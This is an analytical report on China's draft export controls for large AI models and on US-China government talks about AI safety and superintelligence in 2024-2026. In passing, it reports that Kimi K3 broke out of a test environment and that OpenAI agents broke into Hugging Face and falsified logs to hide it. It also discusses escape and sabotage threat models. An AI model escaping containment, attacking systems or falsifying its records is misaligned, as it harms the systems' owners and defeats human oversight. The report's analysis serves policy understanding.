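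No Chinese model was known to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, would reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP after about 32 trillion tokens and the threshold of 10^26 after about 160 trillion.

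The ministries probably took the figure from American rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10^26, as did an export rule that Washington issued in January 2025 and withdrew four months later, and California's AI law still uses it. Chinese companies may not reach this threshold for some time. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company's major releases could be more than a year apart, instead of six months, without overseas data centres, which new American rules restrict.

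Four Chinese models had already passed the threshold of two trillion parameters when ChinaTalk checked: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro also passes it. ChinaTalk found no model from DeepSeek or Z.ai above the threshold, but both companies had models near or above one trillion parameters and could pass it with their next releases.

ChinaTalk considers parameters a better measure than FLOP for Chinese models, because these models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which keeps the FLOP count low. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a company could stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the paperwork. Alibaba seems unlikely to do so. In September it announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

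The ranking condition is the vaguest. A model can qualify through overall performance, skill at a particular kind of work, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify by being popular. Kimi K3's lead in web programming in July would probably have been enough. K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place for completing users' tasks would not, but that model needs a licence anyway because of its size.

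Unlike the two fixed numbers, the ranking condition can't become outdated as models improve. The ministries have promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Under the ranking condition, a Chinese company that built a superintelligence would need a licence to export it, even if the system were small and cheap to train.

### Using a model and possessing it

Whether a foreign customer can get one of these models depends mainly on where the weights end up. The ministry explained this in questions and answers that it published with the draft:

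| How foreigners get access | Is it a technology export? | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | No | No export licence |
| A lightweight version on the customer's own device | No | No export licence |
| The model runs on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Yes | A licence, which can be automatic |
| The model runs on a foreign company's servers | Yes | An ordinary licence |
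| The company publishes the weights | Apparently yes | An automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | No | No export licence |

The draft restricts foreign customers from having their own copy of a model, but not from using a hosted one. Beijing can order a company to cut off hosted access, but a customer with a copy could keep using it whatever Beijing decided later. The Chinese state made a similar choice for its own public in 2023, when it allowed chatbots but made their operators responsible for them. However, the draft does not restrict having a copy inside China.

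Published weights are the exception, because a developer that releases a model's weights publicly gets an automatic licence. For example, a Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to install a private copy of a model above the thresholds on a German carmaker's servers, but if it published the weights, the carmaker could download them. The ordinary licence therefore matters mainly for models that companies keep closed and for the unpublished methods behind open ones.

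In its answer, the ministry lists "open-sourcing" among the kinds of technology export that will get automatic licences, and it promises to clear these exports almost as soon as the company reports them (即报即出). This suggests that publishing weights is an export, though the ministry doesn't say so outright. The registration form also suggests this, since it includes a question about exports made without a contract. Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then published technology and licensed it abroad. By ChinaTalk's count, neither had a model above the two size thresholds, so they may have registered because of the ranking condition or another item in the list, or to be safe.

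Even so, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what an automatic licence would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals for foreign cloud companies to host the best open-weight models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the exemptions as already in force.

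The automatic licence would also cover only items that need a licence, so a company could not use it to publish a model that fell under one of the bans, for example because the model was trained on core data. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including technology on the banned list, so the rule can have little effect after a model is first published.

An automatic licence would change little for a company as long as officials kept granting it. But officials would learn of each release in advance, and they could stop future releases by changing one line of the rules. Until now, to stop a release, the government would have had to find another legal ground or press the company privately. Thorbecke seems right to argue, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is still allowing model releases while making clear that it can stop them.

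### Manus and the sale of companies

A foreign company can also acquire a model by buying the business that owns it. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent start-up that was founded in China but had moved to Singapore. On 8 January the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment, according to the state research centre bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). In April, after a security review led by the NDRC, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

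The announcement would give officials a more direct way to stop such a sale. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user, and when a foreign owner takes control of technology located in China. ChinaTalk says this last requirement effectively turns the Manus case into a rule. Once the catalogue is final, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had first moved its headquarters to Singapore. The draft also lists agent technology separately, so a company like Manus could need a licence even if it didn't own a large model.

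The registration rule's effect on founders who left China before building anything is less clear, because it covers "domestic technology" (境内技术). But companies with research staff in China face a harder choice than before. Foreign investors may be more cautious about them if Beijing can block a later sale. The state is evidently willing to lose some foreign investment to keep the technology under Chinese ownership, which is better evidence of its priorities than its praise for openness.

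### What companies did by November

A month after the announcement, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker hacking skills. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

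The companies had reasons other than the draft, though the timing makes it look like the cause. Alibaba had kept two earlier flagships closed because it wanted to sell hosted access. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates Moonshot's K3.1 Pro to October, so Moonshot would have had to do most of its work on the model before 16 October. It may still have known about the draft, because the ministries consulted leading companies while writing it. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the announcement.

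The companies could also see the danger for themselves. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it didn't try to attack anyone else's website. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

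The draft did not stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights within weeks of the announcement, even though the model is well above the parameter threshold and the ministries consider it sensitive enough to license. It isn't clear whether Moonshot registered first.

### Why restrict exports at all?

The ministry gave security as its main reason. It said hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that controls would keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same phrase in Shanghai. The ministry also wanted to prevent *shikong*, or loss of control.

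In the announcement, *shikong* almost certainly means losing control over where a technology goes, rather than a machine escaping human control. The ministry used the word for all three fields, including solar power, which poses no risk of that second kind. If the ministries had feared that a model might disobey its operator, they would have needed rules on training and testing inside China, because such a model would be dangerous wherever its customers lived. The draft has no such rules. It allows a Chinese company to train a model with any amount of computing power and restricts only what the company may send abroad.

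Security in the ordinary sense explains several other items well. A foreign intelligence service could use a model trained on core data to learn about China's defences, or study a deepfake detector to learn how to fool it. The controls on minority languages may have a similar purpose, since good translation from Tibetan or Uighur would help foreigners follow what people in those regions say. But security is a weaker explanation for the large-model thresholds. A popular model can need a licence even if it has no hacking ability, and foreign criminals may still use a strong hacking model through its website as long as the operator doesn't notice.

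Protecting intellectual property fits those thresholds better. ChinaTalk puts frontier models, chip design and computing clusters in the group controlled for this reason, and it quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi described protecting intellectual property as part of national security. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party newspaper Global Times, also cites analysts who want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The draft protects the training methods and source code that a buyer could use to build its own models. It does less to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers, which they can get through hosted access. That gap does China little harm while American models are better, but it would matter if a Chinese company took the lead.

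The third possible motive is bargaining power. In 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to force the sale of TikTok's American business, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave it a say over the deal. A commentary by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), describes the new controls as bargaining chips to match American restrictions on hardware. The ministry says it isn't targeting any country.

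So far, AI gives Beijing less to bargain with than solar power does. Chinese companies dominate solar manufacturing, and the draft controls some solar equipment without the exemptions it gives AI. American laboratories don't need Kimi K3. Some start-ups and poorer countries do, but Beijing's only leverage over them is the next model. Beijing is offering friendly governments better terms. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get extra help with technology exports for training and joint projects. Yuyuan Tantian praises this special treatment in the same article that calls the Chinese system non-discriminatory. It also hopes that other countries will adopt China's technical standards for export controls, which would give Beijing more influence over global rules.

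China probably drafted the large-model rule mainly to protect intellectual property, and partly for bargaining power, which would grow if Chinese models moved ahead. Both motives imply that officials think the most capable models are worth having. If a Chinese company built a superintelligence under these rules, it could sell hosted access to foreigners without an export licence, but it would need an ordinary licence to install the system on their servers. It might get an automatic licence to publish the weights, though officials would have strong reasons to close that route before the company could use it.

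## US-China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

While China's ministries were drafting export controls on AI models, He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks, was discussing AI with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. The two governments had tried such talks once before, in 2024, but made no progress. Each side publishes its own account after most meetings, so readers can check how much they agreed on.

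### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva for one day in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, meaning disasters that could kill large numbers of people. China sent diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips, though American officials had said before the meeting that the controls were not negotiable.

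Statements afterwards suggest that neither side addressed the other's concerns. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The Biden administration never held a second round of talks.

The mismatch between the delegations explains part of the failure. The American experts had no authority to offer chips, and the Chinese diplomats could not say much about how a laboratory tests its models. But better-matched delegations would still have faced Beijing's suspicion. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that Beijing sees proposed limits on AI as a trap. If the leading country persuades both sides to stop at some point, the other gives up its chance to catch up.

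Sullivan himself had done much to encourage this suspicion. In a speech in September 2022, a few weeks before the first broad chip controls, he said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A Chinese official who remembered that speech could believe the risks were real and still distrust the people warning about them.

### The nuclear statement at Lima

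On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words.

Relations had not improved much in the meantime. In July China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In September about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul had endorsed a document on military AI that included a similar line on nuclear weapons, but China had declined to.

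The two governments could agree on the Lima statement mainly because it required them to give up very little. Neither was planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had already ruled it out in 2022. The statement didn't affect the chip controls. It also required no inspections, which China has resisted for as long as its arsenal has been much smaller than the American one.

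Xi had his own reason to agree. The Party insists that it commands the army, and a launch system that could act by itself would take the country's gravest decision out of his hands. So a leader's wish to stay in control can lead him to accept a limit on AI, as Tegmark expects. But Xi gave up almost nothing by agreeing to this limit, while forgoing superintelligence might be a large sacrifice.

The statement is also limited to the decision to use the weapons and doesn't cover the information that leads to it. An AI system could still analyse satellite data and report incoming missiles to a president, who would have a few minutes to make the decision and no good way to check the system's conclusion.

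### From Mythos to the Washington summit

In Geneva, a Chinese diplomat could suspect the Americans of exaggerating distant dangers to keep China behind. The risks were less hypothetical by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos a month earlier, and Chinese officials worried that Washington might use it against China. Because the Americans had Mythos, China was now the country that might need a warning.

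In Beijing the two leaders agreed on new government bodies for trade and investment, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The arrangements for AI came in September, when He and Bessent led what the Chinese commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade talks in New York (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Officials had already met in Geneva two years before, so it was the first only under the trade consultation mechanism. The ministry said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

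This solved one problem with the Geneva talks, because a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary can make promises that mid-level diplomats and technical advisers can't. But neither man runs an organisation that tests AI models. Putting AI under the trade talks also makes it easier for either government to use safety as a bargaining chip, and a breakdown over tariffs could end the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

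At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At the earlier talks in Geneva, the Americans had done most of the warning. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump's officials were talking to China about guardrails even as he rejected them in public.

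At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the channel should help de-escalate serious incidents. InfoCom points out that the American announcement left out when the channel would start, which incidents would count, and what each side would tell the other. Neither agreement would slow AI development in either country.

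### One dialogue with two names

The American and Chinese accounts of the September agreements match closely, except for the name of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

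The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the term. Four days after the summit, the foreign ministry's spokesperson still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". When Bessent used the term in a speech in November, the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix put it in quotation marks.

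The two sides disagree more seriously about who else should take part. When reporters asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The foreign ministry had said the same after the Geneva talks. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" and prefers arrangements between himself and Xi.

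### What each side wanted to discuss in November

A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been too little time in September and that the November session would deal with specifics. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three topics for that session. The first is a shared way of grading risks, so that both governments mean the same thing by a "major risk" or "serious loss of control". The second is a set of rules for reporting incidents, including how quickly a government must report, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. The third is bringing more countries into the discussion.

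The account uses *shikong*, the ambiguous word for loss of control, but its meaning here is fairly clear. The account asks which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control, and it puts *shikong* next to models escaping (逃逸). That is much closer than anything in Xi's July speech to the fear of an AI system that its operators can't direct. One article by a media account doesn't show what Xi thinks, but it suggests that people around the talks have this danger in mind.

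Beijing also had a practical reason to want strict reporting rules. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, above all the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A duty to report incidents quickly, with consequences for failing to do so, would at first have applied mostly to Americans.

Bessent set out the American agenda in New York on 10 November, at the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned the incident channel and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade,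 technology and other fields and for careful management of disagreements, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Both agendas include incident reporting, but only Bessent's includes testing before release. An exchange on testing would be useful to China, whose compulsory tests for chatbots mostly concern forbidden content. It would also be risky for the United States, because a detailed method for measuring how well a model can break into computers helps anyone trying to build a model that is better at it. Methods for checking whether a model obeys its operators are probably the easiest to share, since neither country gains much from the other's models being disobedient.

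In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Companies can ignore what they hear in an exchange of practices, but shared minimum requirements would bind companies in both countries.

Three days after Bessent's speech, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, also called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI. He told visiting American politicians that the two countries should oppose treating fields such as AI too much as security and political issues, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Chinese officials usually say this when complaining about export controls. So Beijing had not dropped its demand from Geneva, but it no longer seemed to be delaying progress on safety until that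 demand was met.

### Shenzhen and the understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's English report doesn't mention military uses of AI.

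Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting sets no limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

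Bessent may have turned a general exchange about human control into a specific promise. Or the leaders may have agreed on the principle, with Beijing preferring not to commit its army in writing. The second explanation is less convincing because China does discuss military AI publicly. Later in November, it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands on the need for international rules on military AI, according to the Egyptian site El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post. Supporting future rules is less of a commitment than accepting a limit now, so Beijing could have had reasons to publish one and not the other. But both governments published what they had agreed at Lima, which is a good reason to treat the Shenzhen understanding as much weaker.

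Its content is also uncertain, because Bessent described it differently within the same interview. His first version applies to "any military decisions". Taken literally, it would forbid the automatic guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that by approving a campaign once and then letting machines choose thousands of targets.

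The second version is probably closer to what the Americans meant, and it requires very little. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* finds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even an honest government might struggle to tell whether it was complying. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster and act before its enemies. Without clear limits, he thinks, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. If that happened, the machine would in effect make the decisions, even with a human involved in each one.

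In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

At a White House press conference after he returned home, Trump said that "super intelligence" might be "too super", and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a real change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but adds that he gave no details or dates. He had told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the same press conference, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is hard to reconcile with a serious limit on either country.

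### The session planned for late November

The officials' dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Their teams had already held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and attendees. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin described the session as still due that month.

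It is unclear whether the session took place on that date and, if it did, who attended. The lack of an announcement wouldn't prove that either side had cancelled, since the commerce ministry announced the September dialogue only after it was over. Trade officials alone would have had trouble discussing how a laboratory should evaluate an AI agent, so the presence of people who test models would show that the governments had learned something from the Geneva talks.

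### What an incident channel needs

Suppose a Chinese company is training an AI agent and the agent breaks into an American hospital's computers. American investigators trace the attack to servers in China, but they can't tell from the traffic whether the cause is an accident, a criminal or the Chinese army. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem that November in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that The Straits Times quotes. He wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately.

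Setting up a telephone line between Beijing and Washington is easier than making sure each government learns of an AI accident in time to warn the other. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. California's AI law gives companies 24 hours to report a serious safety incident if lives are in immediate danger, but otherwise allows 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis between governments. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the requirement is aimed mainly at attacks on an operator's own systems, not damage its AI does to others.

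The governments also have to agree on which incidents justify a call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Officials would hear about incidents earlier under Triolo's trigger, but many of the calls would concern break-ins that did no damage. Chan's would lead to fewer calls, some of them only after patients had been harmed.

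Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack has no reason to report it. She also thinks news of the most dangerous cases, such as an AI system interfering with the command of nuclear weapons, needs to reach both leaders directly and quickly.

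Whoever answers a call on the channel has to understand what the caller is describing. Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the institutes that already study AI safety or at new regulators. The United States could use CAISI, but it is still unclear which Chinese body would fill that role.

Technical staff can't make a government answer a call, either. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Triolo believes that an AI channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal what a secret model can do, which flaw it used and how the company noticed. The first messages would therefore probably have to be short, covering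 which systems are affected, when the incident started and whether the company has stopped it.

The receiving government also has to decide whether to believe the message. A state could carry out a deliberate attack and then call to say that an AI had escaped. The company's records of what its system did might be unreliable evidence, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Both governments would need a way to confirm an account without relying on the AI system's own records. Routine exchanges about minor incidents would help, because each side could compare the other's reports with its own findings.

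### Chips and the limit of the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The ministry could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States expire as scheduled that month.

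Bessent's department had helped draft the restrictions, so he was negotiating with China over AI safety while limiting how much AI it could build. He sees no contradiction in this. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from such models. Hackers have used Chinese models, but the attack on Hugging Face came from American models.

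In 2024 Chinese officials talked mostly about the chip controls. In 2026 Beijing kept discussing AI risks despite new controls, and Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome at the airport. One explanation is that Chinese officials now take the dangers more seriously. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks instead that Beijing attributes the latest restrictions to divisions within the American government and regards Trump as its best hope of preventing more. In that case, Xi would want good relations with Trump even if he expected nothing from the AI talks. Both motives could be at work, and the meetings so far provide no way to tell them apart, because Beijing has not had to give up anything for safety.

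A common Chinese view is that the American overture is tactical, and that Washington wants calm and some protection against accidents while it keeps China short of chips. The timing of the November rules supports this view, and Bessent comes close to confirming it when he says that competition and military safeguards are unrelated. But a tactical offer can still be worth accepting, because China would benefit from a warning about an escaped American model whatever the Americans' reasons for sending it.

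Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow. He argues that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks. Chan is similarly doubtful about a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI, but he adds that Trump has more room to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. If both are right, a narrower gap would make agreement harder, because Washington would feel less secure and Beijing would have more to lose by accepting limits.

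The Shenzhen meeting does little to contradict McGuire. It added an unwritten understanding that would probably not require either army to change its plans. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. McGuire would look too pessimistic if the two leaders published the same sentence on military AI there, or named the officials who will answer the incident channel. Either step would commit each government to something the other could check.

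## Proposals for joint limits on superintelligence

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have agreed so far would slow AI development. In 2026 several people outside the two governments asked them to prepare limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Under a 2025 proposal, each country would instead threaten to sabotage the other's attempt to build a superintelligence first.

### Slowing down by agreement

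On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories the next day. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but were not asking for a slowdown now.

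OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories didn't specify how pacing would work, which probably made it easier for so many people, and two rival companies, to support it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access to their systems as their own staff have. Companies would then coordinate their pace, and finally countries, including China, would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Musk posted "Dario is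 right".

China is a partner in this plan, but also the reason not to slow down too much. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews (*'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*). If the lead is four to eight months, as comparisons of Chinese open models with the best American ones suggest, American companies could slow down by at most four to eight months in total, which isn't much time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

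So Amodei also wants to widen the American lead. He would ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation. He expects such measures to increase the lead significantly over three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. The measures would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

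A Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party wrote a plan for the governments themselves. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for the September dialogue:

- a direct line for urgent warnings about AI safety;
- a narrow joint definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a working group in which each side explains how it tests and restricts its own models;
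- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public;
- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control.

The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel, which resembles the first, and on regular talks that could serve as the third. The plan doesn't depend on trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the Party has a reason to talk because a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten its rule. It also thinks Beijing is probably less worried about Chinese laboratories, which the Party believes it can handle, than about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

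### Slowing down by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a system of deterrence that doesn't rely on an agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start with spying and covert tampering with a training run, move on to cyber attacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

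The three think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers, since any government would try to stop a rival from building something that could dominate it. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to spell out how they would escalate and to keep large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a data centre would kill few people.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates once it knows it has been attacked, but MAIM requires it to strike first, based on what its spies believe about a rival's laboratory. Gradual progress may offer no obvious moment to act, and spies and satellites may miss progress that comes from a change to an algorithm. Sabotage might also achieve little, because a company with backup copies of its model can resume training elsewhere within weeks. A false alarm could lead to an attack on American or Chinese soil, and the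 victim might respond with more than sabotage.

MAIM also helps the trailing country more than the leading one. It would let China stop an American superintelligence without matching it, which is a good reason for Beijing to like the proposal and for Washington not to. Either country could respond by hiding its data centres, which would leave both knowing less about each other than they do now.

### What the two governments said

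Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. Lianhe Zaobao reported that in Ireland on 13 September, he said guardrails were possible but that "negative" forces were hyping dangers that would never materialise, and that the United States had to beat China. The next day he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. When he later spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi, he still insisted on winning.

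Bessent had given a different reason at a public event on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He objected that American restraint would be pointless if China carried on. He didn't deny that AI was dangerous, and his objection leaves open what he would say if China agreed to stop.

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked about an American company's claim that Chinese AI threatened the United States. In the English version, he said that "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Where the English has "fearmongering", the Chinese text in Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) has "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). Guo was therefore objecting to the description of China as a threat, though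 the English alone could suggest that Beijing thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

On 15 September the ministry added that individual countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone, and that AI needed "true multilateralism". OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects mainly to an American company setting the speed limit. The ministry's statements fit that reading, but a government that wanted no speed limit at all could have said the same. Earlier in the 14 September briefing, Guo had promoted Xi's plan for an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

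Other Chinese reactions were harsher. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Beijing was already annoyed because American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted on it, but said in the same reply that it still wanted constructive talks on AI.

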